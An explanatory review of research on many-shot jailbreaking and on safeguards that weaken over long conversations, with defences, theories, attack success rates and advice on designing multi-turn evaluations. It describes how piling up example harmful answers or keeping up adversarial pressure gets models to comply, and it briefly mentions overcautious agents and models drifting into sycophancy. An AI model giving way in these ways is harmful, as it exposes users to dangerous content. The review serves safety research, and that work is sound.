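In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) flattened the curve that relates the number of examples in a prompt to the likelihood of a harmful reply. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 training examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot prompts that ended in an appropriate reply. They also tested input cleaning, in which the application removes any markers in a user's message that label text as coming from the user or the assistant. Because an attacker could imitate these markers, the training data included imitations too.

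These are the shares of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after 48 harmful examples, or 28 for the third set of requests:

| | Original model | Cleaning only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

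Cleaning alone was enough for the harmful requests but not for the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that cleaning worked partly because such a small model has trouble recognizing imitation labels. Larger models might recognize them more easily and benefit less from it.

After training, adding examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely on three of the four sets. On the first set of harmful requests, it still did, but the likelihood rose more slowly. The researchers estimate that the trained model would start to fail on that set at around 256 examples, about four times as many as fit in its context window.

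This result may not contradict the 2024 result. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with 8 to 65 examples and tested with no more than 48, so they never tested prompts longer than those in training. Anil and colleagues trained with up to ten examples and tested with up to 30. A model could learn to resist prompts of the lengths it saw in training but not longer ones. Ackerman and Panickssery themselves attribute their result to the imitation labels in their training data.

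After the training, the model refused fewer harmless requests and did about as well as before on a test of conversation and on a task it could learn only from examples. But when Claude compared the two models' replies side by side in long, ordinary conversations, it preferred the original model's in 53% of cases and the trained model's in 22%. The trained model gave fewer explanations and lists. The researchers think more varied training conversations would fix this.

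### One refusal at the end

Changing the prompt can also help, without retraining the model. In one test by Anil and colleagues, 205 harmful examples produced harmful answers to 61% of requests for deceptive content. Adding examples of refusals at the start lowered the rate only to 54%, but adding written warnings before and after the user's text lowered it to 2%. They left studying how the warnings affect normal use to later work.

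Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, added a single example after the user's final request, consisting of a harmful question and a refusal. The example was the same for every model and every request. These are the rates of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests:

| | No defense | One refusal at the end |
|---|---|---|
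| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The published table labels these as results with 32 harmful examples. But according to the text, Llama's rate peaks at 63.5% with 64 examples, and Qwen's rises from 22.0% with 32 examples to 39.5% with 256. For these two models, the table therefore seems to report the highest undefended rate at any number of examples, which makes the defense look somewhat stronger than it would in a comparison at 32.

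The position of the refusal mattered. For Llama, the rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. This could explain why refusals at the start did so little in the 2024 test. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports a similar weakness in safety instructions placed in the system prompt. The instructions protected the model less as the context filled with padding, and eventually the model did worse with them than without them.

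The added refusal has only small drawbacks. It added about 0.05 seconds of computing time for a prompt with 64 examples, and lowered Llama's average score on seven tests of general ability from 33.9 to 33.6. On a set of harmless requests that can look dangerous, Llama's refusal rate rose from 8.0% to 8.4% and Qwen's from 1.6% to 3.2%.

GPT-4o and Gemini were much more resistant than the two small models, even without the defense. This doesn't fit the expectation that larger models would be more vulnerable, but the models also differ in safety training and possibly in outside filters, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

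### Examples as evidence about a character

Language models learn from text written by and about all kinds of people, and can imitate many of them. Safety training makes a helpful and harmless character the default. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that examples act as evidence about which character the model is playing. Each malevolent answer in the context makes a malevolent character more likely, as in Bayes' rule. Their formula for the log-odds of that character after n examples can be written as

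log-odds(n) = b + γ·n^β

Here b is the log-odds before any examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and β is less than 1, so later examples add less than earlier ones.

Suppose, as an invented example, that b = −6, γ = 1 and β = 0.5. The malevolent character starts with a probability of 0.2%. This rises to 5% after 9 examples, 50% after 36 and 95% after 81. The result is an S-shaped curve, in which behavior hardly changes at first and then changes quickly around a tipping point. The tipping point comes when the log-odds reach zero, at

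n = (−b/γ)^(1/β)

If safety training lowers b from −6 to −12 but leaves γ and β unchanged, the tipping point moves from 36 examples to 144. This matches the pattern seen in 2024, when training delayed the change but didn't prevent it. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its chat training and found evidence for the same interpretation. It estimates that the training made harmful behavior less likely initially but no harder to bring back with examples.

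Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 examples of yes/no answers from characters such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They also added a fixed direction to the model's hidden state, which should act like a change in b. As predicted, this moved the whole curve toward fewer or more examples. For intervention strengths not used to fit the formula, its predictions correlated almost perfectly with the measured probabilities (r = 0.98).

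The close fit supports the formula as a description of behavior, but it is weaker evidence about what happens inside the model. In small models that Arora and colleagues trained on artificial data, a related Bayesian formula, the power law and a plain S-curve all fit about equally well. The Bayesian formula better predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%, with an error of 0.049 versus 0.062 for the power law. Yes/no questions about personality also suit this explanation because the answers describe a character directly, but complying with a harmful request may involve other processes.

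### Examples as temporary training

Chen and colleagues explain the effect differently. In fine-tuning, each example changes the model's weights slightly. They argue that reading an example in the context affects the model's internal activity much as that change would, although the weights stay the same and the effect lasts only as long as the example is in the context. A prompt full of harmful answers would then act like a small amount of fine-tuning on those answers.

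Their evidence comes from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They placed the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples and reduced the hidden state at the end of the prompt to two dimensions. After one example, this state lay among those for harmful requests, which the models normally refuse. It moved closer to the states for harmless requests with each increase in the number of examples, and by 16 examples it was entirely among them.

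The movement fits the explanation, but crossing into the harmless region doesn't seem to guarantee a harmful answer. Qwen's hidden states had crossed over by 16 examples, yet the model complied with only 22% of requests when given 32 examples. The hidden states come from one request and the 22% from a whole benchmark, so that request may have been one where refusals are easier to overcome. Adding examples also makes the prompt longer, which might itself cause some of the movement. A comparison with equally long prompts of harmless examples would show how much depends on harmful content.

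There are gaps in the mathematics too. Chen and colleagues derive an approximation in which the shift in hidden state is proportional to

(η/n) × (the sum of the training steps that the n examples would produce)

where η is the size of a step. Dividing by n turns the sum into an average. If η is constant, 16 similar examples would therefore shift the state about as far as one does, so the formula doesn't explain why more examples have a larger effect. In their account of the defense, the refusal at the end moves the hidden state of the harmful request back to the safe region. But these models process text from left to right, so later text can't change the hidden states of an earlier request. It can only affect the states that the model uses to write its reply.

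The effect of position is also a problem for the evidence explanation. The formula from Bigelow and colleagues depends on how many examples fit each character, not on their order, so one refusal should cancel roughly one harmful answer wherever it appears. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, one refusal at the end of the prompt outweighed up to 256 harmful answers, but one at the start had little effect. Temporary training could account for this if the latest step had the most influence. The evidence explanation could too, if a final refusal suggests that the character has changed. Researchers could test how much order matters by shuffling a fixed mixture of harmful answers and refusals.

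The explanations are also compatible. Weighing evidence describes the pattern in the model's answers, and a process resembling training steps could produce that pattern.

### Narrow examples and broad misbehavior

In October 2025, Afonin and colleagues released a paper on a related effect called emergent misalignment, in which bad examples about one narrow subject make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers had first seen this in fine-tuned models. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines when it happens. The researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions, many of them on other subjects.

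When the advice appeared as worked examples for the model to continue, 31% of answers were misaligned after the financial advice and 32% after the sports advice. When the same advice appeared as excerpts from documents, both rates were below 1%. One question was about feeling isolated after moving abroad. After the worked examples, Gemini recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt. After the excerpts, it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

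The effect depends heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 showed it more weakly, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 didn't show it at all. More examples didn't always strengthen the effect. With the financial advice, Gemini misbehaved most often after two to eight examples. In longer prompts it refused more often and misbehaved less, which is the opposite of the many-shot pattern.

### What carries over to ordinary chats

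Liu and colleagues also put the eight bad answers into the conversation as the model's own earlier turns, which is closer to an ordinary chat. They tested this with 35 new questions. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, with and without a final instruction to continue in the same manner:

| | No instruction | Told to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, financial advice | 4.8% | 52.4% |
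| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports advice | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, financial advice | 0% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4.1, sports advice | 0% | 19.0% |

On the same 35 questions, Gemini's rate was 53% to 68% when the advice came as worked examples. A few bad answers in the history therefore had little effect on unrelated questions unless something else in the prompt encouraged the model to continue the pattern. But eight answers are far fewer than 256, and the experiment didn't measure whether the model would refuse a harmful request.

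It is also hard to accumulate hundreds of such answers in a real conversation, because the model writes its own side. To collect 100 of them, a user would have to get the model to comply 100 times, starting when its refusals are strongest. Anil and colleagues note that the ChatGPT and Claude websites didn't let users insert an invented history, though programmers can. A user who keeps asking for harmful content will mostly collect refusals, which are evidence for the harmless character.

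Most real conversation histories are mixed. By the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, 20 harmful answers and 20 refusals should roughly cancel out. They did not test this prediction, because all the examples in each prompt pointed to the same character. The effect of position also suggests that the most recent answers could matter more than the total.

The range of subjects in the examples also matters. Anil and colleagues found that examples of discriminatory content alone did not weaken Claude 2.0's refusals of requests for deceptive content, but examples from many other categories did. A long conversation about one risky subject may therefore do little to weaken a model's refusals on another. It may still weaken refusals on the same subject, where the examples match the request most closely.

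The experiments are more directly relevant to applications that put many sample dialogues or old transcripts into the prompt. This material can be as plentiful and uniform as the planted examples, and the developer may not have checked all of it. Labeling it can help. In tests by Liu and colleagues, two kinds of prompt that told Gemini to imitate the reckless advice produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. When a system message identified the advice as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in any of the four tests was misaligned, though the researchers did not try prompts optimized to defeat that message.

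## Safeguards over long conversations

Talking to a chat model for hours, or returning to the same conversation for weeks, is more common than filling a prompt with invented dialogues. In August 2025, after several cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and sometimes fail in long ones. The company wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

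This is good evidence that the problem exists, because OpenAI can observe how its models behave in use and had little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. But OpenAI gave no failure rates or conversation lengths and described no test. It also did not establish the cause. Training might lose some of its influence as the context fills with other text, but a person in distress may also write differently by the hundredth message, and a longer conversation has more chances to include a bad reply.

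OpenAI updated the default model that October. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the share of replies that broke none of OpenAI's rules rose from 87% to 93% in tests about self-harm intent. But an average over a test set can't show whether replies get worse as a conversation continues. To measure that, researchers have to score replies at different points in the same conversations.

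### A user who keeps asking

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, did this with three models with published weights: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B. They used two harmful requests, one for medical guidance that should come from a professional, such as doses, and one for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, so neither side had a more capable model. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

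The researchers count single messages after the opening request, so a depth of 11 is the model's sixth reply and a depth of 101 is its fifty-first. In the shorter conversations, both sides wrote two versions of every message, which produced a tree with 2,048 branches by depth 11. The researchers grew ten such trees for each model and request. For the longer conversations they gave up on covering every branch and sampled 2,500 separate paths for each model and request. These are the shares of replies that Llama Guard labeled safe:

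| | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These are rates per reply, so having more chances to fail in a longer conversation can't explain the decline. Averaged over the six rows, the share of safe replies fell from 96% to 49% by the sixth reply and to about 30% by the fifty-first. Most of the drop came within the first six replies, so a test of that length would have revealed it.

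The first-reply rates are imprecise because each is based on only 20 replies, two from each of ten trees. Gemma's 85%, for example, is 17 out of 20. The results for the long conversations list the same six first-reply rates. These probably come from the short experiment, since a new sample of 2,500 would be unlikely to produce the same six rates. The true values could be several points higher or lower, but the later declines are much too large for this to change the result.

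Two requests are also too few to show how common such declines are. Some of the medical replies counted as unsafe may have been far less harmful than the weapons replies, since general information about a medicine can be useful to an ordinary patient.

### Why the researchers suspect the history

Salmani and Lewis also had Llama Guard label the simulated user's messages. Early in the long conversations, it labeled many of these messages unsafe and most of the model's replies safe. The user's messages then generally became safer while the model's replies became less safe. After a depth of 30 to 40, the share of user messages labeled safe was near or above 50% for much of the conversation.

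If the model had responded only to the latest message, milder messages should have led to safer replies. The researchers therefore suspect that the conversation history contributes to unsafe replies. Earlier requests and the model's partial concessions stay in the context, and a model that has started to help may be more likely to continue. This would fit the many-shot results, where examples of compliance weakened refusals, although here the model wrote the examples itself.

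The comparison isn't conclusive, because a message that looks harmless can still be a request for something harmful. For example, "Can you explain the second step again?" is harmless after a recipe but not after dangerous instructions. Salmani and Lewis make the same point, and warn that a "safe" label doesn't measure how effective a message is at getting a harmful answer.

The simulated user also adapted to the model. After a refusal it could try a different approach, and after a concession it could ask for more detail. A late message may therefore have been more persuasive than an early one, even if its wording was milder. The experiment didn't include the same late message after a different history, which would have helped separate the message's effect from the history's.

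The researchers also didn't test the original request after a harmless conversation of the same length. If the model had still refused as reliably as it did at the start, length alone couldn't have caused the decline. Without that comparison, the effects of length and content can't be separated. Salmani and Lewis therefore describe their result as a decline under sustained persistence and say their experiments don't isolate its cause.

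The labels add more uncertainty because they all come from one automatic judge. The researchers note that a judge that reads the whole conversation might label a harmless late reply unsafe because of harmful material earlier on. It could also label an unsafe reply harmless, since *LongGuard* found that filters often missed unsafe passages surrounded by long harmless text.

### A decline without gradual wear

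A simpler process can produce much the same falling curve as safeguards that weaken a little with every message. Suppose a hypothetical model gives an unsafe reply 15% of the time after a safe one, and a safe reply 10% of the time after an unsafe one. These chances stay the same throughout the conversation.

If the first reply is always safe, the share of safe replies after k more replies is

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75ᵏ

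This gives a 54% share of safe replies at the sixth reply and 40% at the fifty-first, close to the 55% and 38% that GPT-OSS-20B scored on the weapons request. In the example, the model is no more likely to switch from safe to unsafe replies at the fiftieth reply than at the second. The share of safe replies falls because more conversations have already switched, and few switch back.

The example can't be the full explanation, since its curve is almost flat by the twentieth reply, while Salmani and Lewis report further declines near the end of their conversations. But it shows why the reply just before a failure matters. A model that reliably recovered after one unsafe reply would have a much higher long-run share of safe replies, even if its chance of failing after a safe reply stayed the same. For example, raising the chance of recovery from 10% to 50% would increase that share from 40%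 to 77%.

### Single prompts and multi-turn attacks

The models in that experiment are fairly small. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Both researchers work for Cisco, which sells security products and so could benefit if customers worry about the safety of AI models.

They sent each model 2,006 single prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the 15 models, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Here are the success rates for seven of the models, where a lower rate means a safer model:

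| | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

A low failure rate on single prompts doesn't guarantee a low rate in a conversation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same single-prompt failure rate (first column), but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Nova 2 Lite failed on about a third of single prompts, yet it had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of all 15 models. A buyer would therefore rank these models very differently by single-prompt scores than by multi-turn scores.

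The results are less informative about how earlier turns affect a model. All three of Amazon's Nova models failed much less often in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, which suggests that the tests differed in more than the number of turns. Cisco's researchers had deliberately included single prompts that often succeed, and the multi-turn attacks used other tactics. Conley and Chang call their design comparative rather than causal. It shows where each model fails, but it doesn't test the same request after different conversation histories.

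An attacker who can respond to a refusal also gets more than one try. About ten independent tries at GPT-5.4's single-prompt rate would produce its multi-turn rate, and five or six would do so for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the increase may therefore come from the extra tries rather than from earlier turns affecting later answers.

The two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast make a cleaner comparison, because they faced the same tests and differed only in whether reasoning was on. Reasoning lowered the success rate of single-prompt attacks by 10 percentage points and of multi-turn attacks by 45. The larger drop for multi-turn attacks could mean that reasoning helps a model notice where a conversation is heading. It may also protect a model from its own earlier errors, as it did in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task. But Conley and Chang didn't examine the reasoning, so they can't say why it helped.

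More capable models weren't always safer in conversation. The attacks succeeded about 12% of the time against GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, half the rate against the full-sized GPT-5.4.

These figures don't estimate how often ordinary users receive harmful answers. Cisco chose difficult prompts and tested the models without the system prompts and filters that finished products usually add. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang said such protections "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it".

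### When earlier turns make a model more careful

Carryover can also strengthen safeguards. Simhi and colleagues found that a refusal is often followed by another refusal, although runs of similar requests may explain much of that pattern. The nine commercial models Jordan tested also became more cautious after a single harmless exchange.

A model can also become too cautious. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for programmers, includes advice on how to "keep caution from piling up" when agents hold back routine work or ask for approvals they don't need. A safety test that counts only harmful answers would miss this problem and might give an overcautious model a better score.

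Earlier messages can also reveal a danger that isn't apparent from the latest one. A user might ask what time the night shift ends at a particular warehouse, which is an ordinary question on its own. But if the user said twenty messages earlier that they wanted to hurt a former colleague who works there, the model should not help them find out, and should try to calm the situation.

In this case the fresh-context baseline is a poor standard for judging the reply, because a model that gave its usual answer would show no carryover and still fail. The same kind of harmful late answer can therefore have two opposite causes. The history may have weakened a refusal the model would have given in a fresh context, or the model may have made too little use of what the history revealed.

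Salmani and Lewis mainly tested for the first cause, since their opening requests were openly harmful and the models nearly always handled them safely. OpenAI's hotline example could involve either cause. The model may have gradually accepted a way of talking about suicide that it would have challenged at the start, or it may have treated a late question as routine because the user's statement of intent came hundreds of messages earlier.

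The difference matters for choosing a remedy because starting a fresh context removes the warning signs along with the earlier concessions and pressure. If a person in crisis opened a new chat, the model would have no record of the crisis.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes new training and safety summaries to address this problem. The summaries are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are separate from the notes ChatGPT uses to personalize its answers. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

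OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations that it had designed to be difficult, and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. These are the reported improvements:

| | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across separate conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI published no absolute rates, so we don't know how often the model still fails. An increase of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave the model failing in two out of five conversations, or from 64% to 96%, which would leave it failing in one out of 25.

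The percentages do limit how well the model could have done before, because a rate can't exceed 100%. If the 50% is a relative increase, the model had given the intended response in at most two thirds of the long self-harm conversations. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the earlier rate was at most half. For harm to others within one conversation, the corresponding limits are 86% and 84%. These limits apply only to OpenAI's difficult test cases, but they suggest that long conversations about self-harm were still a serious weakness nine months after the company's first statement.

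OpenAI attributes the improvement within a conversation to the model detecting when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. This addresses the problem of using too little of the history. A model could get much better at this and still comply with an openly harmful request after a user repeats it fifty times, so the results don't show whether OpenAI has fixed the decline it described in 2025. They also don't separate the effect of the new training from that of the notes, but the notes mainly connect separate conversations, so training probably accounts for most of the gain within a single one.

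The quality of the notes matters because later conversations depend on them. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The memory systems that Bensal and colleagues tested often kept a user's mistaken belief but lost the assistant's objection to it. A safety note could be similarly misleading if it recorded a violent plan but left out that the plan belonged to a character in the user's novel. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between ordinary replies with and without the notes, but that comparison is weak evidence of how wrong notes affect the few users who have them.

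### Results for newer models

Anthropic publishes more detailed figures in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In September 2026, it reported results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. For the multi-turn tests, policy experts described a user's personality, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the user's messages. A conversation passed only if the model behaved appropriately throughout.

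The table covers suicide and self-harm. The first two columns are for the model as programmers receive it, without a system prompt, and the last is for the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds its own:

| | Single messages, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
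| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% (±14) | 100% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.7% | 54% (±14) | not available |

Repeated chances to fail are unlikely to explain the drop from 99.3% to 60%. If each reply had an independent 0.7% chance of failing, a conversation would need about 73 replies before its chance of passing fell to 60%.

But the two tests also use different standards. A single reply passes if it doesn't facilitate harm, while a conversation has to meet criteria specific to its subject. For example, Anthropic's experts noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, even in replies that discouraged it and directed the user to other people for help. They considered this acknowledgment undesirable in any context. A reply like that could count against a conversation without containing harmful instructions, so the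 40% of conversations that failed weren't necessarily dangerous.

The scores are also uncertain. If the margins are 95% intervals, a margin of 14 points implies a sample of only about 50 conversations. Without a system prompt, the five models scored between 54% and 69%. Even the lowest and highest scores have overlapping margins, so the scores don't clearly improve or decline from one model to the next.

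The system prompt made a much larger difference, raising Fable 5.1's score from 60% to 94% on suicide and self-harm and from 84% to 100% on child safety. Before the launch, Anthropic had added an instruction that steers the model away from describing self-harm as effective. A companion app built on the same model without such instructions has weaker safeguards. Even with them, the protection may weaken during a long conversation, because *Constitutional adapters* found that safety instructions in a system prompt lost much of their effect as the context filled with padding. Anthropic's figures can't show whether this happens on claude.ai, since each conversation gets one score rather than a score for each reply.

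Anthropic's reviewers also read the transcripts and reported that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user intended, and that it "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn". The second pattern resembles what OpenAI described in 2025. Neither was pervasive, but Anthropic lists the model's ability to sustain its judgments over a long conversation as an area for improvement.

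OpenAI reports progress on both problems. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", and responds more safely when the danger comes from the broader context instead of an explicit request. The overview gives no rates for either improvement, so neither can be compared with Anthropic's or Cisco's figures.

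All of these tests predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, which came out later in the autumn, so the exact rates for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Pro are a poor guide to the models people use now. The gap between single messages and conversations has persisted across successive models. In September 2026, it was still large for Anthropic's models without a system prompt, but much smaller with one.

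## How to design multi-turn evaluations

A gap between scores on single messages and on conversations, like the one in Anthropic's tests, doesn't by itself reveal how much the earlier turns matter. What a multi-turn test can show depends largely on who writes the history. These are four common designs:

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | How different models respond to the same words | The script can't react, and may contain replies the tested model would never write |
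| Simulated user who adapts | How often whole conversations go wrong | The simulated user may not behave like a person |
| Continuation of a real conversation | Whether a model can take over a real situation and handle it well | The conversations are a selected sample, and another model wrote the earlier replies |
| One final question after different histories | How much the history changes the answer | The histories are partly artificial, and the result covers only one reply |

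### Fixed scripts

An evaluation can script the user's messages and let the tested model write its own replies, but the conversation may then stop making sense. For example, the third scripted message might be "Let's go with the cheaper one" when the model has recommended only one product. *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticizes benchmarks with prewritten user messages for producing unnatural and shallow conversations.

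A script that fixes both sides of the conversation stays coherent and gives every model the same context, but the tested model didn't write the earlier replies. Researchers call such replies off-policy, and the model's own replies on-policy. *CONFETTI* (2025), which tests whether models call software functions correctly during a conversation, puts the correct earlier replies into the context at every turn. The paper warns that a model can copy the style of these replies, and even learn from them which calls depend on others, so its scores on later turns may be too high. A model that would have made an early mistake also continues from correct replies instead.

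The quality of a scripted history can change which model ranks higher. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) describes a role-playing test with two versions of each history. The user's messages and the story events were the same in both, but the character's earlier lines were well written in one and degraded in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro after the well-written version and below it after the degraded one.

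A model's failure rate late in a conversation is a weighted average over the histories that could come before:

failure rate = Σ P(history) × P(failure | history)

Suppose a model's earlier replies are careful in 95% of conversations and careless in 5%, and it later fails 2% of the time after careful replies and 30% after careless ones. Its overall failure rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. A test that scripts only careless replies would measure 30%, and one that scripts only careful replies would measure 2%. Each figure is correct for its scripted history, but neither is the model's failure rate in its own conversations. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) similarly notes that if a test uses a fixed set of responses that differ from what the model would produce, the measured risk can differ from the risk in use.

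### Simulated users

A simulated user writes each message after reading the tested model's last reply. The tested model writes its own side of the conversation, so the weights in the formula are its own, at least for that kind of user. This design is less useful for identifying causes. Salmani and Lewis, for example, found that safe replies became rarer as a simulated user persisted, but the user's messages changed along with the history, so the history alone may not explain the drop.

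Simulated users also differ from real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, then compared them with 31 simulators talking to the same agent. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

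The simulated users were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at once and seldom seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of objecting. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that makes the agent's success rate higher than it is with people. More capable models didn't reliably simulate users more realistically.

How much the gap between simulated and real users matters depends on what the test measures. When GPT-4o played the customer, success rates at each level of difficulty differed from those with people by about 10 percentage points on average, not much more than the 8 points between groups of people. But the 12 general-purpose models in the main results scored only 22 to 61 out of 100 for communication style, compared with 87 for people. A simulator may therefore be good enough to estimate how many bookings an agent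 completes, which fits the view in *SimulatorArena* that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people. It would be a poor way to measure everyday sycophancy, because a simulated user that rarely objects gives the model few chances to cave in. A researcher can instruct the simulator to apply pressure, but the test then measures how the model responds to a determined opponent rather than a typical user.

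Simulated users could each be believable but all write in the same polite, patient way. Checking whether each conversation looks realistic would miss this, so *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares simulated and real users as populations, using 1,000 real conversations from 16 areas of chatbot use.

### Taking over a real conversation

In one form of prefilling, researchers take a transcript of a real conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the tested model write the next reply. This way, they don't have to invent the user's messages.

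In December 2025, Anthropic published results from this method alongside results from single messages and multi-turn scenarios. For the prefilled self-harm test, it used conversations that people had shared through a feedback button and in which they had expressed mental health struggles or suicidal thoughts. Older Claude models had written the replies and had sometimes handled the situation badly. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the earlier replies may have been sycophantic and the model had a chance to correct course:

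| | Single messages with clear risk | Multi-turn scenarios | Prefilled real conversations | Corrected course after possible sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% | 16.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.3% | – | – | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% | – |

The first three columns show how often the model responded appropriately to messages about suicide and self-harm. On single messages, the older Opus 4.1 was 1.4 points behind Opus 4.5. It was 30 points behind in the multi-turn scenarios and 55 in the prefilled conversations, so a developer who tested only single messages would have missed most of the improvement.

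As with Anthropic's later tests, the difference between two columns doesn't measure the effect of the history, because the situations and standards differ. For example, the multi-turn test also checks whether the model asks clarifying questions and offers help without being overbearing. Anthropic considers the prefilled test harder, yet Opus 4.5 scored five points higher on it than on the multi-turn scenarios.

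The sycophancy results are compatible with the better ones from another Anthropic test, because a model that seldom becomes sycophantic can still be bad at changing direction when it takes over an already sycophantic conversation. In the other test, one Claude model acted out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges and another graded the transcript. All three 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher score in the takeover test to training that emphasized pushback, which users can find excessive. Anthropic reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5.

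### Why these are not deployment rates

The test measures how often Opus 4.5 corrects course after another model has written part of the conversation. It doesn't measure how often Opus 4.5 would become sycophantic by itself, so the 10% doesn't mean that it is sycophantic in 90% of conversations. As a hypothetical example, suppose Opus drifts into sycophancy in 2% of its own conversations and corrects itself in 10% of those. Then 1.8% of its conversations would stay sycophantic. If Haiku drifts in 5% and corrects itself in 37% of those, 3.2% would stay sycophantic. Haiku would then do worse in use despite its better test score.

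Anthropic took the sycophancy conversations from a broad set of older ones without selecting for bad replies, so some may have contained nothing to correct. In those, continuing in the same direction could be the right response, and a perfect model might therefore score well below 100%.

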